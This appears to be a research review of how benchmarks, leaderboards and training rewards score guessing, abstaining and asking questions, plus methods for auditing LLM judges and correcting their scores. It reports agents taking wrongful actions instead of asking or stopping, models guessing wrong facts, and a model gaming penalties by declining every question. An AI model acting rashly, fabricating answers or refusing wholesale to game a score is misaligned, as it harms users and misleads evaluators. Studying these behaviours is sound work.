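With *c* = 0.1 and no extra penalty for a wrong action (*L* = 0), the agent should ask whenever its guess is less than 90% likely to be right. If *L* = 3, it should ask below 97.5%. Final-state grading sets *L* to zero. It also doesn't penalize questions when someone can answer them, at least until the agent runs out of turns, but an agent that asks when no one can answer fails the task. Neither case is like working with a busy user who will answer one good question but not ten.

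HiL-Bench puts a price on questions with a score called Ask-F1. It combines the share of gaps that the agent resolved (recall) with the share of its questions that targeted a gap (precision):

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, for an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. The score counts only the gaps that the designers registered, so a sensible request to confirm something else lowers precision as much as a pointless one.

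The training reward penalizes questions much less. A question gains 0.3 if it finds a gap and loses 0.1 if it doesn't, so asking raises the expected reward when the chance of finding a gap is above 25%. In a task with four gaps, each newly found gap also adds 0.25 to the final reward, which lowers that threshold to about 15%. A model that maximized this reward would sometimes ask a question that it expected to have only a one-in-six chance of finding a gap. That may be a reasonable way to teach a model that rarely asks, but a user might want a stricter rule.

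AgentAbstain's paired scoring penalizes a needless question as much as a rash action. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian measure the trade-off for a safeguard that checks each action before the agent takes it. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios, the safeguard blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and left 75% to 92% of the authorized scenarios usable.

### Did the grading make agents rash?

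These tests give good evidence that many agents proceed when they should ask or stop, but much less evidence about why. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian blame an incentive they call compliance bias. Human raters tend to prefer confident answers that complete the task, benchmarks score completion, and companies track completion rates and the number of turns. This is a plausible account of what developers reward, but it doesn't measure how much those rewards changed any agent.

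There are other possible causes. An agent can't ask about a gap it hasn't noticed, and the GPT models in HiL-Bench seldom noticed one. In AgentAbstain, 74% of the failures in the three situations that arise during the work came after a tool had returned the warning sign. The agents either missed its significance or ignored it, and the results don't show which.

Differences between models also suggest that public benchmarks don't push every agent the same way. Across recent generations, the Claude and Gemini models improved at abstaining by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at abstaining. Their developers face the same leaderboards but may train with very different private rewards.

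Rashness is not always the main fault. Yang and Shi count wrongful changes separately from failures to make any change. In the 13 combinations of model and domain that they analyze most closely, single agents made a wrongful change 55 times (about 10% of the runs where they should have changed nothing) and failed to act 126 times (about 9% of the runs where they should have changed something). GPT-5-nano made 40 of the 55 wrongful changes.

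The most direct link between benchmark scoring and training comes from *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which trains customer-service agents to cope with broken tools. In some of the training tasks, every route to success is blocked, so the agent should stop and hand the problem to a person. Neither the benchmark nor the training reward gives credit for this. The reward is up to 1 for a completed task and up to 0.3 for actions that match the reference solution. The researchers deliberately left out a reward for abstaining because they worried that agents would learn to stop too early, and they relied instead on written instructions about when to stop. They also excluded the impossible tasks from their main test of task success because the benchmark can't score a correct stop. The paper documents the incentive in a real training run, but it doesn't show that the agents became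 less willing to stop.

None of these studies compares the same agent trained with and without credit for stopping when it should, as TruthRL did for factual questions. HiL-Bench comes closest, but it shows only that rewarding a model for asking can teach it to ask, not whether earlier rewards had taught it not to.

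## What benchmark and leaderboard scores reward

Binary grading matters in practice only if developers compete on scores that use it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give practically no credit for saying "I don't know". At least one prominent leaderboard now penalizes wrong answers. Its results show that models guess at very different rates, even though their developers face much the same incentives.

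### Ten influential benchmarks

The survey began with four leaderboards in June 2025. Two combine existing benchmarks. The Capabilities leaderboard of HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, has five, and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard has six. Three benchmarks appear on both, so together they contribute eight different benchmarks. The other two each rank models on a single benchmark, either SWE-bench or Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields.

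Most of the ten benchmarks mark each answer or solution right or wrong. IFEval checks whether a text follows instructions such as avoiding commas, so "I don't know" could pass only by accident.

WildBench is the one benchmark that gives some credit for stating uncertainty. LLM graders score responses to real users' requests from 1 to 10. The rubric assigns 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user meaningfully, and 5 or 6 to a "fair" response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" fits the first description, so it can score lower than an answer with invented facts. Kalai and colleagues inferred this from the rubric and don't report testing how the graders score actual abstentions.

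Whether guessing on WildBench has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know" depends on how harshly the grader scores wrong answers. Suppose a right answer gets 8 and "I don't know" gets 3.5. If a wrong answer gets 5.5, guessing always scores higher. If a wrong answer gets 1.5, guessing has a higher expected score only when the model has more than a 31% chance of being right.

HLE also asks models how confident they are and reports their calibration error, but its main score is accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination either, because a model that is always wrong but reports 0% confidence gets a perfect score, as it would on the Brier score.

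Four hand-picked leaderboards are a small sample, and the survey leaves out benchmarks that credit abstention. HELM has some, such as BBQ, a test of social bias in which the right answer is often that the question can't be answered. But the survey was about the scores that get the most attention, and the selection seems fair for those. Google and OpenAI both report results on several of the ten benchmarks when they release models.

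Since then, the benchmarks have changed more than the way they treat abstention. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. HLE has a cleaned-up, 1,000-question successor, HLE-Diamond. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond, it asks models for a confidence score but grades only whether the answer is right, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

The firm's Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks into one score. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, list the ten it used in late 2025, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and HLE from the survey. Version 5.0.1 has nine, and only HLE-Diamond descends from the survey's ten benchmarks. Most of the others test agents or long professional tasks, and grade them with software tests or rubrics.

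The index now includes AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers, but most of that benchmark's weight goes to accuracy. The part that favors abstaining over answering wrongly makes up 5% of the index. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts AA-Omniscience in its chapter on responsible AI, which fits Kalai and colleagues' complaint that the field treats hallucination separately from general ability.

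### What caution costs on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to measure the effect of accuracy scoring. They first compared two OpenAI models, with and without an open rubric that gave credit only for correct answers and told the model to make its best guess. The table shows the results in percent.

| Prompt | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
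| Question only | o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| Question only | GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| Told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| Told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

With the question alone, o4-mini is 4.6 points more accurate, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models know that they should guess, GPT-5-mini comes out 1.6 points ahead. So its lower accuracy in the first comparison came from its willingness to abstain rather than from knowing less. (OpenAI's 2025 summary of the research gives somewhat different percentages for these models, but the order is the same.)

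Telling GPT-5-mini to guess instead of abstaining raised its share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9, so fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses was right. If each wrong answer had lost about a tenth of what a right answer earned, abstaining would have scored as well as guessing.

The second experiment tested whether accuracy discourages a technique that reduces errors. The researchers used a simple consistency check:

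1. The model answers the question twice.
2. The same model compares the two answers.
3. If they agree, the first one becomes the final answer. If not, the final answer is "I don't know".

The table shows each result without the check, then with it. The first three columns are percentages for the ordinary prompt, calculated from the paper's rounded scores. The last two are scores out of 100 when the prompt stated the scoring rule, with an error penalty of 0 or 1.

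| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

Under the ordinary prompt, the check reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy. A developer who tried it on Gemini 3 Pro and looked only at accuracy would see a 10-point drop and might abandon the check, even though it eliminated about two-thirds of the wrong answers. When the prompt stated the rule, the check raised every model's score, so the same developer would have a reason to keep it.

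The gains at L = 0 come from a modified version of the check. Abstaining is pointless under the L = 0 rule, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. Accuracy rose because the model had a second attempt to choose from. The comparison is still reasonable, since a developer who knows the rule would adapt the technique to it, but it doesn't show that abstaining can raise accuracy.

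The check also looks worthwhile without an open rubric. When the researchers applied a penalty of 1 to the answers from the ordinary prompt, without telling the models, the check raised all four scores too. The main advantage of stating the rule is that the check no longer lowers a model's accuracy score.

Ordinary accuracy also exaggerated the differences between models. Claude Opus 4.5 was 12 points behind GPT-5 with the ordinary prompt but only 4 points behind when both were told to guess, because Opus had left a third of the questions unanswered.

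The experiment simulates a developer's choice and doesn't show what any developer decided. The check also needs three model calls per question instead of one, and the researchers didn't adjust for cost. A developer might therefore reject the check for reasons unrelated to leaderboards.

### How AA-Omniscience scores a model

AA-Omniscience tests models on obscure facts in 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering, without search tools or other help. GPT-5 wrote and filtered the original 6,000 questions using authoritative sources. The prompt tells the model to give just the answer, and says that admitting it doesn't know is better than getting the answer wrong.

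An LLM grader puts each reply into one of four categories. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" without a figure counts as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues use two main scores:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

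The net score is the threshold rule with L = 1. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't answer correctly, which is easy to mistake for the share of all its answers that are wrong. Consider two invented models that each answer 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
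| Model A | 80 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 11% |
| Model B | 20 | 20 | 60 | 25% | 50% |

Model B has the lower hallucination rate but gives twice as many wrong answers. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it can't produce the right answer, so it is a better measure of the model's habits than of how far a user can trust its answers.

The benchmark treats some hedges as abstentions. In one example in the grader's prompt, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been either of two philosophers. Although one of the two is right, the grader is told to mark the reply as not attempted. That seems fair for a reply that names two candidates, but a grader might extend the example to a model that says it isn't sure and then gives one correct name.

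The rate can also distort the Intelligence Index, where accuracy is worth up to 10 points and one minus the hallucination rate up to 5. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 9. It earns 7.9 points for accuracy and 2.14 for its hallucination rate of 12/21, or 10.04 in total. If it had correctly answered one of the questions it skipped, it would have earned 8.0 and 2.0, or 10.00. The total falls despite the extra correct answer because the same 12 errors are now a larger share of the questions the model didn't get right. The net score would rise from 67 to 68.

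### Accuracy and guessing across models

The most accurate models on AA-Omniscience have often been ones that guess frequently. The table combines results from Jackson and colleagues with later ones from VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* and the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Values marked "about" are calculated from the other two columns.

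| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 58% | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 88% | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | about 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 67 |

The last row uses version 1.1 of the benchmark, from October 2026. This version has 3,000 questions and leaves out many that had become too easy, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

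Gemini 3 Pro led on net score when VentureBeat reported it, despite a high rate of guessing, because it was much more accurate than its rivals. GPT-5.5 also gained 14 points over its predecessor, mostly by recalling more facts, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A penalty for errors therefore doesn't force developers to reduce guessing, since they can also raise a model's net score by improving its recall.

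Hallucination rates differ widely among the newest models. Artificial Analysis' November 2026 announcement *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October announcement *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The current leaderboard lists Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort with 4%, so the rate can depend on the effort setting as well as the model.

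The two Gemini models have the lowest hallucination rates, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. But neither Gemini model is in the top three for accuracy or net score, where three settings of Claude Fable 5.2 take all three places, with accuracy of 77% to 79%.

### Do leaderboards cause guessing?

The survey and the SimpleQA experiments don't show that developers trained or chose models differently because of accuracy scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers do, but give no example of a developer rejecting a more cautious model because of its accuracy. OpenAI concedes in its summary of their work that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

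Their theory also traces the errors to the first stage of training, when models learn to predict text. Some facts appear too rarely in that text for a model to learn them reliably. Under the theory's assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. They use leaderboards to explain why further training hasn't eliminated these errors.

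The training experiments support part of the causal claim. In TruthRL, for example, rewarding only correct answers nearly eliminated abstention. But a developer might choose that reward even without leaderboards, because right-or-wrong grading is simple and cheap.

As with agents, the differences between models show that leaderboards don't determine how cautious a model is. Recent hallucination rates for models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic range from 4% to 59%. The rate can also change quickly between one developer's models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

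Despite these differences, leaderboards could make every developer's models guess more than they otherwise would, while other decisions determine which models guess most. To measure this effect, we would have to know how much the same models would have guessed if the main benchmarks had penalized errors.

The addition of AA-Omniscience to the Intelligence Index is the closest thing to a natural experiment, and the results are mixed. Version 4 of the index gave accuracy and the hallucination rate a weight of 6.25% each. Gemini's hallucination rate fell soon afterwards, as we would expect if developers respond to the index. But GPT-5.5 came out later with a rate of 86%, and Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's rate fell substantially only with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, to 51%. Training can begin well before a model's release, so the timing can't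 show whether the index had any influence.

GPT-6 Astra was also slightly more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it guessed much less. This suggests that accuracy scores discourage abstention less between model generations than the SimpleQA experiment implies. A check that makes a model abstain more will lower its accuracy, but a new model may know enough additional facts to make up for the loss. The incentive to favor guessing is probably strongest when a developer compares two versions of a model that know the same things.

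Developers also have reasons to advertise fewer errors. OpenAI included a hallucination rate among the launch metrics for GPT-6 Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found that OpenAI changed this rate from 4.2% to 2% on launch day, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate. Both Astra figures are far below the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured, which shows how much a "hallucination rate" depends on the test and the definition. If each developer can choose its own test and definition, publishing the rate does little to offset the incentive to raise a standard accuracy score.

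### Objections to penalizing wrong answers

People usually want an answer, and a model that often declines may be less useful to them. The consistency check made Gemini 3 Pro abstain on 30% of questions and lowered its share of right answers by 10 points. Kalai and colleagues reply that a good model can still guess when the user wants a guess, as GPT-5-mini did when told to. They also say they chose the check for its simplicity and that other techniques are more effective or cheaper. The experiments had no users, so they don't show how many unanswered questions users would accept in exchange for fewer errors.

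The choice of penalty can also change which model ranks higher. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 was right on 39% of questions and wrong on about 49%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku was right on 16% and wrong on about 22%. The table shows their scores under three penalties.

| Error penalty L | GPT-5 (high effort) | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 5 |
| 1 | −10 | −6 |

The order reverses at a penalty of about 0.8. Jackson and colleagues set the penalty at 1 but suggest that a future version might use 0.5, which would put GPT-5 ahead again.

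Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics with several penalties. AA-Omniscience does this only in part, because its prompt tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer but not how much better. A model can therefore follow the instruction and still miss its best net score by abstaining too often.

Rewarding abstention also allows a different kind of gaming, in which a model declines every question. Such a model would have had a net score of 0, placing it fourth among the 36 models in the original test. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that no model came close to doing it. The most cautious one still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%. The strategy is also less competitive now that the best net score is 67. Kalai and colleagues' proposal further protects against it by including a test with no penalty, in which a model that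 always abstains gets no points.

On its own, the hallucination rate rewards models for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis reported that MiniCPM5-1B ranked first on an earlier version of the leaderboard, with a rate of 1%. A model that small presumably knows few of the answers and declines most of the questions. In the Intelligence Index, a model that always abstained would get all 5 points for not hallucinating, compared with about 2 for Claude Fable 5.2. But the abstaining model would get no points for accuracy, so its total would be well below Claude Fable 5.2's.

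Kalai and colleagues argue that some questions will always be unanswerable, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public, so better models and web search will not remove every reason to guess. Even so, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HALLUHARD* that GPT-5 with web search gets 95.1% of SimpleQA questions right, which is close to the limit because an estimated 3% of the benchmark's items contain errors.

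Models still make many errors on harder tests. Fan and colleagues held 950 conversations with each model about law, medicine, research and coding, and asked for citations. Even with web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 30%, which is roughly the share of its checkable claims that lacked support. Often the source existed but didn't contain what the model attributed to it. The score covers only the claims a model makes, so it doesn't measure how many unsupported claims the model could have replaced with an honest "I don't know".

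## How to audit a grader and correct its scores

To measure a grader's bias for or against caution, an auditor gives it planted cases and counts its errors on cautious and direct outputs separately. The auditor can also use these counts to correct a model's score, but a correction that ignores the difference between the two styles can still rank the wrong model first.

### The steps of an audit

1. Write down when caution earns a pass. For an agent that edits staff records, the rule might say that asking for an employee's ID passes only when the ID is missing. Hedges, refusals and reports of failure each need a rule of their own.
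2. Build planted cases in four groups: good cautious outputs, bad cautious outputs, good direct outputs and bad direct outputs.
3. Have at least two people label every case by the written rule. They shouldn't see the grader's verdicts, the intended labels, or both versions of a matched pair.
4. Mix the planted cases with ordinary items, and grade everything with the same prompt, software and settings.
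5. Compute the false-negative gap and the false-positive gap. The second is the false-positive rate on bad cautious outputs minus the rate on bad direct ones. Verdicts that an LLM judge declines to give need their own count.
6. Repeat the audit whenever the judge, its prompt or the kind of output changes.

Two requests and two replies are enough to fill all four groups:

| Reply | The request omits the ID | The request includes the ID |
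|---|---|---|
| "I need the employee's ID before I continue." | Good, cautious | Bad, cautious |
| The agent edits a record. | Bad, direct | Good, direct |

A judge that looks only at the reply can't beat chance on these cases, because each reply is right once and wrong once.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, used the same principle to test whether judges detect when an answer cites an outdated internet standard. For each outdated standard, they wrote one wrong answer and several correct ones. One correct answer cites the same old standard, but in response to a question about a date when it was still in force. A judge that rejects every answer citing an old standard would catch the error but also reject this correct answer. In their pilot, an open model with 32 billion parameters did roughly that. A test with only wrong answers would have missed the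 problem.

They also asked each judge for a reason and counted an error as caught only if the reason was right. Reasons also help when auditing how a grader treats caution. If a judge fails "I think it's Canberra" because "the model did not answer", it has mistaken a hedge for an abstention. If its reason is that the capital is Sydney, the problem is probably the judge's factual error rather than the hedge. But asking for reasons can change verdicts, so an auditor should collect them in a separate run.

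The fourth step matters because the same model can behave differently in different software. Bellibatlu and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the coherence of summaries twice under identical instructions. The two ratings matched 99.8% of the time through the ordinary interface, but only 68.4% of the time through an agent program that sent the items in batches of fifty. An auditor who tested one of these setups would learn little about the other.

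A new prompt also requires a new audit. In the same study, rewording the instructions lowered agreement on coherence ratings by 18 percentage points more than repeating them did. The extra loss was about 6 points for factual accuracy and 3 to 5 points for the two pairwise tasks. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures a judge's accuracy, its robustness to bias and the overlap of its errors with other judges' errors separately, and a new judge could be better on one and worse on another. Repeating an audit takes little work because the human labels stay valid and only the grader has to run again.

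### How many cases to plant

The number of cases depends on the smallest difference that the auditor wants to detect. Let *a* and *b* be the error rates in two groups, and *m* their average. The usual formula for the number of cases in each group is

*n* = [1.96√(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84√(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))]² / (*a* − *b*)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the rates are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it exists.

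| False-negative rates to tell apart | Cases per group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 25% | 49 |
| 5% and 15% | 140 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |

An auditor who wants to tell a 5% rate from a 15% rate therefore needs about 140 good cautious outputs and 140 good direct ones. Measuring the false-positive gap equally well takes about 280 bad outputs, bringing the total to roughly 560 planted cases.

If the grader rejects 21 of the 140 good cautious outputs and 7 of the 140 good direct ones, the gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 17. That is good evidence of a bias, though its exact size is uncertain.

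Testing each answer in two versions, one with a hedge and one without, can reduce the work. If the grader never rejects the direct version while accepting the hedged one, about 76 pairs are enough to tell a 5% error rate from a 15% one. If errors on the two versions are unrelated, it takes about 143 pairs, and matching doesn't reduce the work.

### How planted sets go wrong

An audit is unreliable if its labels are wrong. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a rebuilt version of their benchmark reused some responses in several comparisons and gave them contradictory labels. A judge that reasoned correctly and consistently would have been marked wrong on nearly half of the preference items.

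The same version had a subtler fault. The software assigned instructions to items in a pattern that matched the alternation between correct and incorrect answers, so anyone who knew which pair of instructions an item used could work out its label. The researchers say each fault passed every check they had at the time. They now run 32 automatic checks before each release, including one for contradictory labels, and a check that can't read its data counts as a failure.

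They also recommend checking how well a rule that requires no understanding would score. To audit how a grader treats caution, one could try the rule "fail everything that contains 'I think'". With four equal groups, this rule should be right exactly half the time. A higher score would mean that cautious cases are more often bad than good, so a grader could look accurate just by penalizing caution.

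Using AI to write the answer key saves labor but carries a large risk of errors. Before their study of internet standards, Shah and colleagues tried their method on Indian rooftop-solar regulations, using a key that an AI system had helped build. Human reviewers reached a different outcome on 18 of 60 candidate cases, which the researchers dropped. Reviewers also accepted only 57% of the supposedly correct answers they checked, and a person agreed with the automatic scoring of judges' replies 70% of the time, short of the planned 95%. Shah and colleagues moved the solar study to an appendix and based none of their conclusions on it.

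Errors in the answer key can create a false gap. If 15% of the "good" cautious cases are really bad, compared with 5% of the "good" direct ones, a perfect grader will reject those cases and appear to have a false-negative gap of 10 points. This could easily happen, because it's often harder to decide whether caution was warranted than whether an answer was right. The auditor should therefore compare how often the human labelers disagree in each of the four groups. Badly written cases have a similar effect. In the PolyJudge-Uncertain pilot, unnatural hedges made a judge look biased.

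### Correcting a pass rate

If the audit finds errors and the developer can't fix the grader straight away, the Rogan–Gladen correction estimates what the pass rate would have been without those errors. Two epidemiologists published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

Let θ be the true share of good outputs, q1 the pass rate on good outputs and q0 the fail rate on bad ones. The grader passes some good outputs and, by mistake, some bad ones, so the observed pass rate is

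p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0).

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

The denominator is J, the difference between the grader's pass rates on good and bad outputs.

The table uses two invented models, one that writes cautiously and one that writes directly. The grader correctly fails 90% of bad outputs from both (q0 = 0.90), but it passes 80% of the cautious model's good outputs (q1 = 0.80) and 95% of the direct model's (q1 = 0.95). The last two columns show each score corrected with that model's own q1 and with the average q1 of 0.875, respectively.

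| Model | Truly good | q1 | Raw score | Corrected with own q1 | Corrected with pooled q1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70% | 0.80 | 59% | 70% | 63% |
| Direct | 65% | 0.95 | 65% | 65% | 71% |

The cautious model is better by 5 points, but its raw score is 6 points lower. Separate corrections restore the true order, while the pooled correction widens the false lead from 6 points to 8.

When two models share q0 and q1, the correction subtracts the same amount from both raw scores and then divides both by the same J. J is between 0 and 1 for any grader that is better than chance, so the correction widens the gap between the scores but keeps their order, even if the grader ranked the models wrongly.

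Most real models are cautious in some outputs and direct in others. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses, correcting within each group and combining the results. The same approach works for cautious and direct outputs. For example, 30% of a model's outputs might be cautious and have the first model's rates, while the other 70% are direct and have the second's. Its raw score would be about 63%, and its corrected score would be 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 65% = 66.5%.

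The correction assumes that the grader makes errors on the planted cases as often as on ordinary outputs of the same quality. The share of good outputs can differ between the two sets, so the planted set can be half good and half bad. But if the planted hedges are stronger than the model's usual ones, the audit will overestimate the penalty and the model's corrected score will be too high. Real outputs that people have labeled are therefore safer for correcting scores than invented ones, although invented pairs are better for showing that a hedge caused the difference in score.

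### How certain the corrected score is

A corrected score is less certain than it looks, because q0 and q1 are estimates too. If *n* is the number of graded outputs, and *m*0 and *m*1 are the numbers of bad and good planted cases, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[p(1 − p)/*n* + (1 − θ)² q0(1 − q0)/*m*0 + θ² q1(1 − q1)/*m*1] / J².

With 1,000 graded outputs per model and 140 planted cases per group, the corrected scores for the invented models are 70% ± 8 points for the cautious model and 65% ± 5 points for the direct one. The margin of error on the 5-point difference is nearly 10 points, so an audit large enough to reveal the bias can still be far too small to show which model is better. With 10,000 graded outputs per model and 400 planted cases per group, that margin falls to just under 5 points.

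The auditor can narrow the interval by using unequal numbers of good and bad cases. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend a pilot with about ten of each, followed by more good cases if most outputs pass or if the grader makes more errors on good outputs. Their approximate rule would give the cautious model about two good cases for each bad one.

In simulations of a judge with q0 = 0.7 and q1 = 0.9, using 1,000 graded outputs and 200 labeled ones, about 95% of the corrected intervals contained the true value, while intervals based on the raw score almost never did. The correction also moved the average error in six chatbots' win rates towards zero when GPT-4.1-mini replaced the human voters on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. But the intervals there were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate closely matched models.

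### What happens when models share a correction

Sharing one correction across models requires fewer labels, which are expensive. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested how this affects real comparisons. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Two judges then read each model's reasoning without its final choice and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. Because the questions have an answer key, Fiedler knew the true difference in the models' accuracy.

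The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points. The shared correction uses error rates measured only on Qwen's answers.

| Subject | Judge | True difference | Raw | Shared correction | Separate corrections | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |
| Math | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
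| Math | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Gemma 3 was slightly better than Qwen in biology, but the shared correction put it 22 to 33 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both judges passed about 75% of Gemma 3's correct answers and at least 97% of Qwen's. Fiedler didn't examine why, so the difference in pass rates may have nothing to do with caution. But it shows that a grader's pass rates for two models' correct answers can differ as much as the invented example assumes.

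Separate corrections removed the false certainty but were nearly useless in biology, where the interval ran from about −64 to +53 points with Mistral Large as the judge. The interval was so wide because the correction divides by J, which was only 0.09 for Mistral on Gemma 3, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error in the estimates.

PPI++, short for prediction-powered inference, handles weak judges better. It starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust them:

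estimate = share of labeled outputs that people passed + λ × (grader's pass rate on all outputs − its pass rate on the labeled ones).

If people passed 72% of a labeled sample, and the grader passed 62% of that sample but 59% of all outputs, the sample was probably a little better than average. With the grader's weight λ set to 0.61, PPI++ estimates an overall pass rate of 72% − 0.61 × 3% = 70.2%. It chooses λ to minimize the estimate's variance, so a useless grader gets almost no weight. However, each model needs its own labeled outputs. In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead by about 10 points.

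Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, ΔJ, with confidence intervals. A ΔJ clearly different from zero is a reason not to share a correction between models, but a ΔJ close to zero doesn't make sharing safe. For math, the interval for ΔJ included zero under both judges, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a significant lead when the models were practically tied.

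The size of the error follows from a formula that Fiedler derives. If a correction uses q1* and q0* in place of a model's own q1 and q0, then with many labels its bias is

[θ(q1 − q1*) − (1 − θ)(q0 − q0*)] / J*.

For the invented cautious model, this is 0.70 × (0.80 − 0.875)/0.775, or −6.8 points, which accounts for the drop from 70% to 63%. The formula also shows why J alone isn't enough. If a grader has q1 = 0.95 and q0 = 0.80 for one model and the reverse for another, J is 0.75 for both and ΔJ is zero. But the grader is strict with one model and lenient with the other, so sharing a correction would distort the comparison. An auditor should report both error rates, which is also an item on Fiedler's checklist.

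### Regression with a term for caution

*Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, uses regression to estimate a grader's biases and the tested models' quality at the same time. People and automated graders score the same outputs. The regression then predicts each score from who graded it, which model wrote it and any other features the researcher includes, such as the output's length.

None of the paper's examples has a term for caution, but adding one is simple. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the equation could be

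log-odds of a pass = b0 + b1 × *automated* + b2 × *cautious* + b3 × *automated* × *cautious*,

where *automated* is 1 for the grader and 0 for a person, and *cautious* is 1 for a cautious output and 0 for a direct one. The coefficient b1 measures how much more lenient the grader is than people on direct outputs. The coefficient b3 measures how differently it treats caution. Applied to the two invented models, with people's verdicts matching the true rates, b1 is 0.01 and b3 is −0.49. The grader is therefore almost exactly as strict as people on direct outputs, but its odds of passing a cautious one are 39% lower than they would be if it treated the two styles as people do.

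This method has some advantages over a plain table of error rates. Hedged answers are usually longer, and a length term can separate a penalty for hedging from a penalty for length. The method is also Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient, which helps when there are few labels. It can also distinguish a consistent difference in strictness from random disagreement. In one of the paper's simulated examples, a standard measure of agreement between graders was below zero but rose substantially after the researchers removed each grader's average strictness.

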